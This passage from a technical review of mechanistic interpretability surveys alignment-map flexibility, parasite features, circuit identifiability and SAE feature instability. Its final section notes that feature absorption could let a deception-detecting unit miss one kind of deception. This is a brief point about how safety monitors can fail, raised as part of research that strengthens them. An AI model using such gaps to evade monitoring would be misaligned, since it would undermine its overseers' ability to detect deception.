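In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that DAS has a similar loophole. If φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions. The proof covers swaps whose values come from real inputs or from earlier swaps.

| Condition | What it provides |
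|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are | Spare activations that no input produces |
| Every layer gives different inputs different activations | A way to recover the input from any layer |
| At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | An activation that gives whatever answer a swap requires |
| The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, with one to spare in each layer | A place for each of the algorithm's variables |
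| The network solves the task | Agreement with the algorithm when there is no swap |

The adding network shows how such a map can work. Each activation identifies its input, so φ can recover (1, 2, 3), compute 1 + 2 and place the sum in a coordinate reserved for s. The other coordinates keep the rest of the information, including z. After the swap, the coordinate for s holds 9 while the others still describe the base input. No ordinary input produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 12. The network then gives the predicted answer, although φ computed the sum.

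Most of the conditions are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding, and acknowledge that the third can fail in theory. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation.

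The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one, using reversible neural networks as flexible alignment maps. In one task, a small three-layer network received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. When the maps were limited to rotations, IIA for an algorithm that first compares the objects in each pair fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the algorithm's variables are hard to find there. With the flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. It also exceeded 80% on a network with random weights.

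The second task was a version of the Mary and John task, in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible map reached 100% IIA on random versions of all sizes. The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they can't do the task. But their activations still contain information about the names, and a flexible map can compute the answer from this information and then output an activation that produces it.

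A low IIA can also mislead. Another proposed algorithm for the matching task stores the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including the flexible one. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the object but the map was too small to isolate it. A failed search is evidence against an algorithm only if the search would probably have found the variable had it been there.

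### Restricting the map to linear functions

The usual response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This assumes that a network stores each variable along fixed directions in its activations. The Pythia results give the assumption some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect IIA only after full training, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of a task.

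One reason to expect linear storage, according to Geiger and colleagues, is that later layers can easily read information in that form. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But they cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who studied small recurrent networks that store each symbol's position in a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction. A linear search could miss a variable stored this way and lead the researcher to reject a correct algorithm.

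Linear maps can also make a wrong algorithm look right. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" would continue with "are". Pythia-1B does not follow the rule, but the researchers found a map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates.

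It worked by linking two unrelated directions. One separated masculine from feminine subjects, and the other shifted the model between singular and plural verbs. The researchers call such a link a parasite feature. This resembles the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, except that the direction that changes the output need not be dormant. The model may use it for ordinary grammar.

No linguist would propose the gender rule, so that result is harmless in itself. The same paper has a more worrying case, in which Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the variable from the second problem into the first should change the answer to 81. Rotations could not align this variable with the model, but the slightly more flexible map could. Three further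 checks suggest that the match was spurious:

- **Geometry.** The direction that separated problems with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could line up.
- **Ablation.** Removing both dimensions left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random pairs of dimensions gave 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13.
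- **Other amounts.** The researchers could also link the carry information to changes in the answer other than ten.

The ablation result is the weakest of the three, since other components might have compensated, and 98.8% is slightly below the range for random pairs. The third check is stronger evidence, because carrying a one from the units column can only change the answer by ten.

Knowledge of the subject can help rule out such maps before the search. The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using linguistic theory to set falsifiable limits on alignment maps. A theory of English agreement would exclude the gender rule. It is less clear what would exclude the carry variable, because carrying is a valid way to add. Restricting φ to rotations did exclude it in this experiment, but the researchers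 prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

### Unseen cases and simpler maps

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. In the 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map for the Mary and John task on one set of names and tested it on another, and IIA was low. The high scores on random models came from tests with new sentences that reused the training names, so whether a test detects this overfitting depends on how much the new cases differ from the training examples. Parasite features also passed tests on held-out examples.

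Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and centre their reply on generalisation. In their view, an unrestricted map does show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but this may explain very little. A good explanation should predict what the network does in situations the researcher has not yet examined. For instance, if a network compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by a general matching algorithm, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear maps to help predict whether a model would answer correctly on variants of a task, such as price comparisons in an unfamiliar currency.

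This reply assumes that the network represents new inputs in the same form as old ones. If it represents arrows differently, the map will fail on arrows even though it was right about faces. The researcher should then narrow the claim to faces instead of discarding it.

A third option is to penalise complicated maps, on the assumption that a network stores the variables it uses in a form that a simple map can find. Results from training also gave this assumption some support, since simpler maps became sufficient as the Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned the task. But nobody has a principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. If a linear map reaches 85% IIA and an eight-layer map reaches 99%, which one scores better overall depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. The debate over simple and powerful probes had the same problem. Reporting IIA for several kinds of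 map, on both trained and random networks, at least lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of penalty.

### Comparing every step

IIA compares only outputs, so the network's intermediate steps can differ from the algorithm's without lowering the score. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose four conditions, called axioms, that also cover these steps. They divide the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps. For each step, the researcher supplies a function α that translates activations into the algorithm's symbols and a function γ that translates symbols back into activations.

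| | All steps up to step i | Step i alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal state** | The algorithm, run from the start, reaches the same state as the network | The algorithm's step i, applied to the network's previous state, gives the network's next state |
| **Final output** | The output stays the same when the algorithm replaces all the network's steps up to i | The output stays the same when the algorithm replaces only step i |

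Each condition must hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The left-hand column is necessary because errors can add up across steps. If ten steps each fail on 2% of inputs, the whole algorithm could fail on up to 20%.

To estimate ε, Palumbo and colleagues count the failures on test inputs and report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With no failures in n tests, the estimate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 80,000, that is 0.0000374, so even a perfect test result doesn't give an ε of zero.

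They applied the conditions to a two-layer transformer they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten clauses of the form "A or B", where A and B are true-or-false variables or their negations. There are at most five variables, and the model must decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The model was right 99.76% of the time.

The proposed algorithm reads the clauses in the first layer and tests assignments in the second. Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and the second layer tests them with 34 neurons, each of which responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model classifies the formula as satisfiable. Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the neurons. The simpler one lists the assignments that activate each neuron, while the other uses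 decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Upper limit on failures | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Preserving the model's answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Preserving the answer without boosted activations | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists predict the neurons less well but preserve the answer better, so a researcher who looked only at outputs would choose the less accurate description of what happens inside the model. The last row concerns how γ translates symbols into activations. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they put the algorithm's results back into the network. Without this boost, the replacement changed many more answers, so the good output scores depend partly on this choice.

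Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published explanation of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had concluded that the model turns the numbers into sines and cosines at five frequencies and then, for each possible answer c, adds up terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). These terms all reach their maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder. The explanation passed with an ε of 0.000335, which again means no failures on the test set. But this test counted two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on the final answer. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place and compared them, ε was 1, the worst possible value, which means that the algorithm's intermediate values don't match the network's even though it gives the right answers.

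The four conditions do not limit α and γ, so the problem with flexible maps remains. If activations identify the input, an unrestricted α could compute the algorithm's state from scratch, and an unrestricted γ could return any activation that leads to the right answer. The translations in these two studies were fairly simple, such as averages, thresholds and linear maps, and much of the results' value depends on that simplicity.

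### Proofs of accuracy

All of these tests use a sample of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) instead uses explanations to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. The models were one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a short sequence.

A model that takes a sequence of four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. An explanation makes a shorter proof possible. If the attention head puts most of its weight on the largest number and copies that number to the output, the researcher can calculate, for each possible largest number, how much the smaller ones could interfere in the worst case. One calculation can cover many sequences.

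In this approach, a wrong explanation can make a guarantee useless, but it cannot make it false. If the head often attended to smaller numbers, the worst case would be bad, and the proof might guarantee only 40% accuracy for a model that is right 99% of the time. Proof length also matters, because checking every input gives the best possible guarantee without any explanation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern added up, because a short proof has to assume the worst about each one.

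These stricter standards have worked only on very small models. The 2-SAT transformer has roughly 400,000 parameters, going by its published dimensions, and the other models each have a single layer. Researchers have run DAS on Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 20,000 times as large as the 2-SAT model. But a high score at that size can mislead, as the carry variable shows.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggest getting around the size limit by showing that a large model uses the same algorithm as a small one and then studying the small one. They create variants of each model by changing components that do not matter for the task, and check whether the activations of one model's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other model's variants. The score is 1 if there is no such difference and 0 if variants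 of the same model are always more alike.

Among small transformers with known algorithms for the same task, those that sorted their input scored an average of only 0.01 against those that counted. On the Mary and John task, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family but 0.13 between them, consistent with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. By this test, Pythia's models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters use the same algorithm. But Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits for the models, including the large ones, to know which components they could safely change. The comparison also uses linear similarity between activations, so it relies on the same assumption about how networks store information as a linear alignment map does.

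## Whether one circuit or algorithm is singled out

Sun and Toneva compare two models to see whether they use the same algorithm. A single model can also match several algorithms, or match one algorithm in several places. If all these matches pass the same tests, researchers who report only one have chosen it for some other reason, perhaps because their search found it first.

### Identifiability

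A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. If P(θ) is the distribution that the parameter θ produces, this means that

P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) only if θ₁ = θ₂

Suppose a signal passes through two hidden units that preserve fractions a and b of it, and a researcher can record only the result. The data depend only on the product ab, so fractions of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same results as 0.64 and 0.5, and collecting more data won't distinguish them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that certain small networks have this ambiguity. It also shows that setting one hidden unit to a chosen value removes the ambiguity, so whether a mechanism can be identified depends on the available experiments as well as on the network.

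In another example from the paper, a network with loops and one without give identical outputs at a set delay, so testing those inputs and outputs can never tell them apart. Recording one internal unit favours the right network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. He and colleagues state the general rule in terms of D*, the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the researcher's claim false. If D* is 0, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, keeping the chance of a false claim at or below α takes an average of at least ln(1/α) / D* trials. For α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, that is about 30 trials.

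Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, called an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. An explanation, in their sense, consists of a circuit and a mapping from its activations to the variables of an algorithm. Two explanations conflict only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, so a rough summary does not conflict with a detailed account. Explanations that meet both conditions conflict if they differ in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out.

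### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could list and test candidate explanations. They tried both of the usual research strategies, one starting from a circuit and the other from an algorithm.

| Starting point | Candidates | Number that passed |
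|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Every sub-network, run on its own | 85 computed XOR perfectly |
| Circuit | Ways to read a perfect circuit's neurons as logic gates | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Algorithm | Ways to map two candidate algorithms onto the neurons | 159 had an IIA of 100%, with some for each algorithm |

The 159 are "minimal" mappings, a count that leaves out any mapping contained in a larger one.

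To interpret a circuit, the researchers went through its neurons layer by layer and looked for logic gates that fit. Suppose a neuron activates at 0.1 when both input bits are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. A cut-off of 0.3 makes the neuron an OR gate, and a cut-off of 0.7 makes it an AND gate. Both readings fit, and each allows different readings of the neurons in later layers. The researchers found a total of 45,543 explanations across 85 circuits this way.

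Some of these explanations differ less than the total suggests. The paper's appendix lists 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network of the same size. In one, a neuron computes the OR of its two inputs, while in another it copies the first input. The first input is 0 only when both of the network's input bits are 1, and the second is 1 only when both bits are 0. OR and copying give different results only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which no pair of bits can produce. A researcher could separate these two explanations by forcing that combination on the neuron, but not by running the network normally.

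Starting from an algorithm was more selective. Only four of the 56 XOR formulas of the permitted depth had a valid mapping in the appendix's network. The IIA test therefore ruled out 52 algorithms but could not distinguish between the remaining four.

When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These figures leave out networks in which they found no explanation. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the researchers tested only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

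Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates learned at once rose to four, then showed no further significant change. This is probably because a network learning more tasks has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

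The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST dataset, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can continue into each of these, so the whole network would have at least 3,209. But the part they searched has layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, which is hardly bigger than the XOR network, so the result is weak evidence about wide layers.

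One toy network is enough to show that a perfect circuit score or an IIA of 100% does not guarantee a unique explanation. It can't show how many rival explanations there are for a circuit in a language model, especially since XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added to them, and many explanations can fit so few inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

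Preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether a researcher should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on explanatory virtues, describes how to measure simplicity as an open question.

### Rival circuits in language models

Yavuz also tested uniqueness with the two-step questions, such as the one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. The 12 neurons patched for each question have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could patch every one. A subset was sufficient if patching it made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

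The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Among the questions on which the full group changed the preferred answer, 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma had two sufficient subsets with no neuron in common.

Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results and calls the finding exploratory.

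Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.5, any six neurons can reverse the preference, so the group splits into two sufficient halves. If the margin is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six. In the real models, the effects were roughly additive, though a subset's effect tended to be somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Two separate subsets may therefore be parts of one mechanism spread over many neurons, not two mechanisms. The results also apply only to the 12 neurons Yavuz selected, and a subset that can change an answer is not necessarily what normally produces it.

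Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for rival circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2. They trained a mask that selects a small share of the connections between components, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each picks the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They share 96 connections out of the 2,351 that appear in either:

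overlap = 96 / 2,351 = 4.1%

The overlap is small, but it is about twice the roughly 46 connections that two random selections of the same sizes would share. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

They then ran the search 20 times and found only 11 connections that appeared in every circuit, which they take as evidence against a common core. But random selections of this size would almost never have one connection in common across 20 runs, and the penalty discouraged overlap between circuits. The 11 connections alone reached over 90% accuracy, and three of them reached 86.7%. The circuits seem to share a small core with many interchangeable additions.

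Chen and colleagues reply that no part of the core is indispensable. Removing any one of its three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, though removing any two cut it to about 31%. The three connections form a single chain, so it is unclear why removing a second does so much more damage than removing the first. Removing all three from the circuits the researchers had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded all three found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the full task. The researchers could still find accurate circuits without the core if they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks.

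The three-connection circuit may also work differently from the full model. Its chain runs from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues classed as a negative name mover because it lowers the score of names it attends to. With every other connection removed, the head gets no information about which words to attend to, so it probably attends to all of them equally. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit would perform at chance on sentences in which both names occur twice, whereas in Wang and colleagues' test the full model ranked the right name higher in 76.6% of such sentences.

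Stricter criteria can reduce the number of rival circuits. With another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they only had to produce the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for all words.

Circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C", and must continue with "D". They used tokens that ranged from rare to common in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency. Connections found with tokens of one frequency generally worked for tokens of other frequencies too, and a shared core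 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Using the same procedure, they found that the circuits for the two rules differed in structure and function. This makes their finding of no difference in the copying task more convincing, although the tests did not cover individual features or word positions.

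*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that circuits obtained through different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. One possible reason is that a new analysis choice can change what a circuit has to achieve, whereas changing token frequency does not change the task or the criteria.

A precise enough definition can single out one circuit. He et al. looked for the smallest set of attention heads that, when patched with activations from another sentence, usually makes the model give that sentence's answer. They tested GPT-2 Small and five models with the same architecture that differed only in their random starting point. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient. GPT-2 Small had no sufficient pair and needed three heads, even though all six models had accuracy between 98.9% and 99.8%. The number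 of heads needed also depended on the cut-off for success. At 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others three.

### When two explanations count as one

The number of rival explanations depends on when two explanations count as the same. Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two places as two explanations, since each implies a different path from input to output. Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Two XOR algorithms that match the same network could therefore still be different, because another network might match only one of them. By this standard, the 159 mappings contain at most two interpretations.

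Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva treat the variants they create of each model as a sample. In each of n rounds, they check for both models whether the model's activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the other model's. If s is the number of times this is true, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 0 when each model is always closer to its own variant (s = 2n), and 1 when s = n.

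The congruity score does not give a clear boundary between "same" and "different". In the test on small transformers, sorting scored only 0.01 against counting, while four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another. A researcher has to decide whether 0.43 indicates one algorithm with variations or several related ones.

The method's reliance on known circuits is also a problem when a model has more than one accurate circuit. If two such circuits overlap by 4%, choosing one would allow changes to nearly all of the other. The variants, and perhaps the score, could then depend on which circuit the researchers found.

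### Whether uniqueness matters

A model might complete the Mary and John sentence by dropping any name that occurs more than once, or by picking the name that occurs least often. The two rules give the same answer whenever one name occurs once and the other twice, as in all of the original test sentences. They differ if "Mary" occurs twice and "John" three times, because the first rule then leaves no name, while the second gives "Mary".

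Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that there is a true mechanism to find. They call the network's own computation its "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, which is a stronger requirement than giving the same output. On this view, the two rules can't both be right, even if no one has tried the new sentence. A researcher could look inside the model for a signal that distinguishes three occurrences from two, which only the counting rule requires.

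This gives researchers a reason to keep testing even when outputs agree. But matching an algorithm's steps to activations requires a mapping, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough mapping can make a wrong algorithm fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts, purpose and required precision, so a unique mechanism could still have several good explanations.

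Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic alternative, which is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model well enough for the purpose at hand. They point out that Wu and colleagues partly defended subspace patching on these grounds. For someone who will only use the model on sentences with one repeated name, the dropping and counting rules are equally good. But when the purpose includes untested inputs, as it usually does in safety work, success on the old sentences gives no reason to prefer either rule, and choosing the wrong one could lead to a wrong prediction on the inputs that matter most. Pragmatists can partly address this problem by stating which inputs they expect an explanation to hold for, which also gives others a claim to test.

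*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Mechanisms in biology and neuroscience span several levels, and no level is the only mechanistic one. For example, a researcher could describe a model as counting names and also describe the attention heads that do the counting, and both descriptions could be true. But the counting and dropping rules make different predictions about the same sentence, so they can't both be complete accounts of how the model handles it. Describing the network at several levels doesn't resolve that conflict or the ones in the XOR study, where the researchers kept the level of description fixed.

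Some rival explanations may always make the same predictions, as Méloux and colleagues illustrate with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, two formulations of classical physics that posit different underlying quantities. If two explanations of a network agreed on every possible input and intervention, no experiment could distinguish them, and choosing between them would matter little. For most rival circuits in language models, researchers know only that the circuits agree on the inputs and interventions tried so far, so it is worth searching for a case where they differ before treating them as equivalent.

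## Whether learned features belong to the model or to the method

The circuits in the previous section consist of attention heads, MLPs and neurons, which are parts of the network itself. SAE features come from a second network, with its own size, training data and random starting point. If changing any of these produces different features, it is hard to argue that the model uses one particular set. Hu and colleagues conclude that SAE features, taken as mechanisms, are underdetermined.

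### Why different dictionaries can score equally well

An SAE's decoder has one direction for each unit, and together these directions form its dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active units. In both cases the score depends only on how accurately and sparsely the dictionary reconstructs the activations, so two different dictionaries can score equally well.

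Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE has three directions in that plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active units, and they have the same average sparsity penalty because one dictionary is a rotation of the other. Yet each direction in one SAE is 60° from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5. Real models may contain such shapes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites earlier work on a cluster of SAE units in GPT-2 whose combined output forms a cycle for the days of the week.

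Even when one dictionary is best, training may not find it. The loss has many local minima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. A mostly wrong dictionary can also score well, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of units and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. The recovered features were mostly the most frequent ones.

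### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the units of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a unit as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

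By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 units. SAEs with about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia reduced the share of unmatched units only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the units in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared units have convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the unit was active. Its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A good label is therefore weak evidence that a second training run would find the same feature.

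*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured this for individual features by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each unit, it calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The share averaged about 75%. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the SAEs were smaller, the model and layer were different, and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

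Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE | Active units | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each unit) | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

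All four rows describe the same layer of the same model, so instability is partly a property of the method. But the unstable features also mattered less. The researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, because the unstable ones were active less often, and removing the stable ones still did more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

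Longer training reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the main TopK setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction is a poor guide to when features have settled. They compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction only modestly worse than the reference, but 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, the reconstruction was very close and 29% matched.

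### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find a "canonical" set of units, meaning one that is unique and complete and whose units can't be broken down further. They used SAEs with 768 to 98,304 units on GPT-2 Small.

One experiment tested completeness by inserting units from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A unit that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it probably duplicates something already there. Units with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every unit in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. In the two smallest SAEs compared, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 units (43%) had no close counterpart in the other.

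One of these units responds to "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error also rose, from 2.23 to 2.52, so these inputs are harder to reconstruct in general. But the rise was about twice as large for the smaller SAE, which suggests that it misses the phrase instead of representing it more coarsely.

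A larger dictionary can also learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six units can have one for each of three colours and three shapes, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine units can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty on activity therefore favours "blue square" over the simpler "blue" and "square".

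The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It broke a unit for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Being able to divide a direction also doesn't prove that the model treats it as a combination, since later layers could still use the Einstein direction as a whole.

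### Feature absorption

A related problem arises when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that an SAE can lower its loss by switching off the general feature whenever the specific one is active.

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and h, each of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is s + h. An SAE with a separate unit for each direction has a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. But it could give the "short" unit the combined direction (s + h)/√2. That unit alone, with an activity of √2 ≈ 1.41, reconstructs the activation exactly. The "starts with S" unit is then inactive on "short", and the penalty on total activity is lower.

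Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small artificial example, where the general feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The average activity for the two features would be:

- separate units: 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30
- absorption: 0.20 + (0.05 × 1.41) = 0.27

The SAE learned the second arrangement, so the general unit did not activate in a fifth of the cases where its feature was present. When the two features occurred independently, the SAE learned both correctly.

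The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. Unit 6510 of one SAE looked like a detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was not active on "short". Unit 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction aligned only about a fifth as strongly as unit 6510's with a probe for the letter S, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating unit 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Ablating it no longer had much effect once the part of its direction along the probe was removed.

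The ablations are strong evidence that the information had moved to another unit, because they tested what the model used. Chanin and colleagues found this absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where the general unit is completely inactive and a single other unit dominates. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, more training data did not consistently reduce absorption.

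Absorption is a particular problem for safety monitoring because a unit for deception might activate on most examples but not on one familiar kind of deception that has its own unit.

### When a dictionary is provably recoverable

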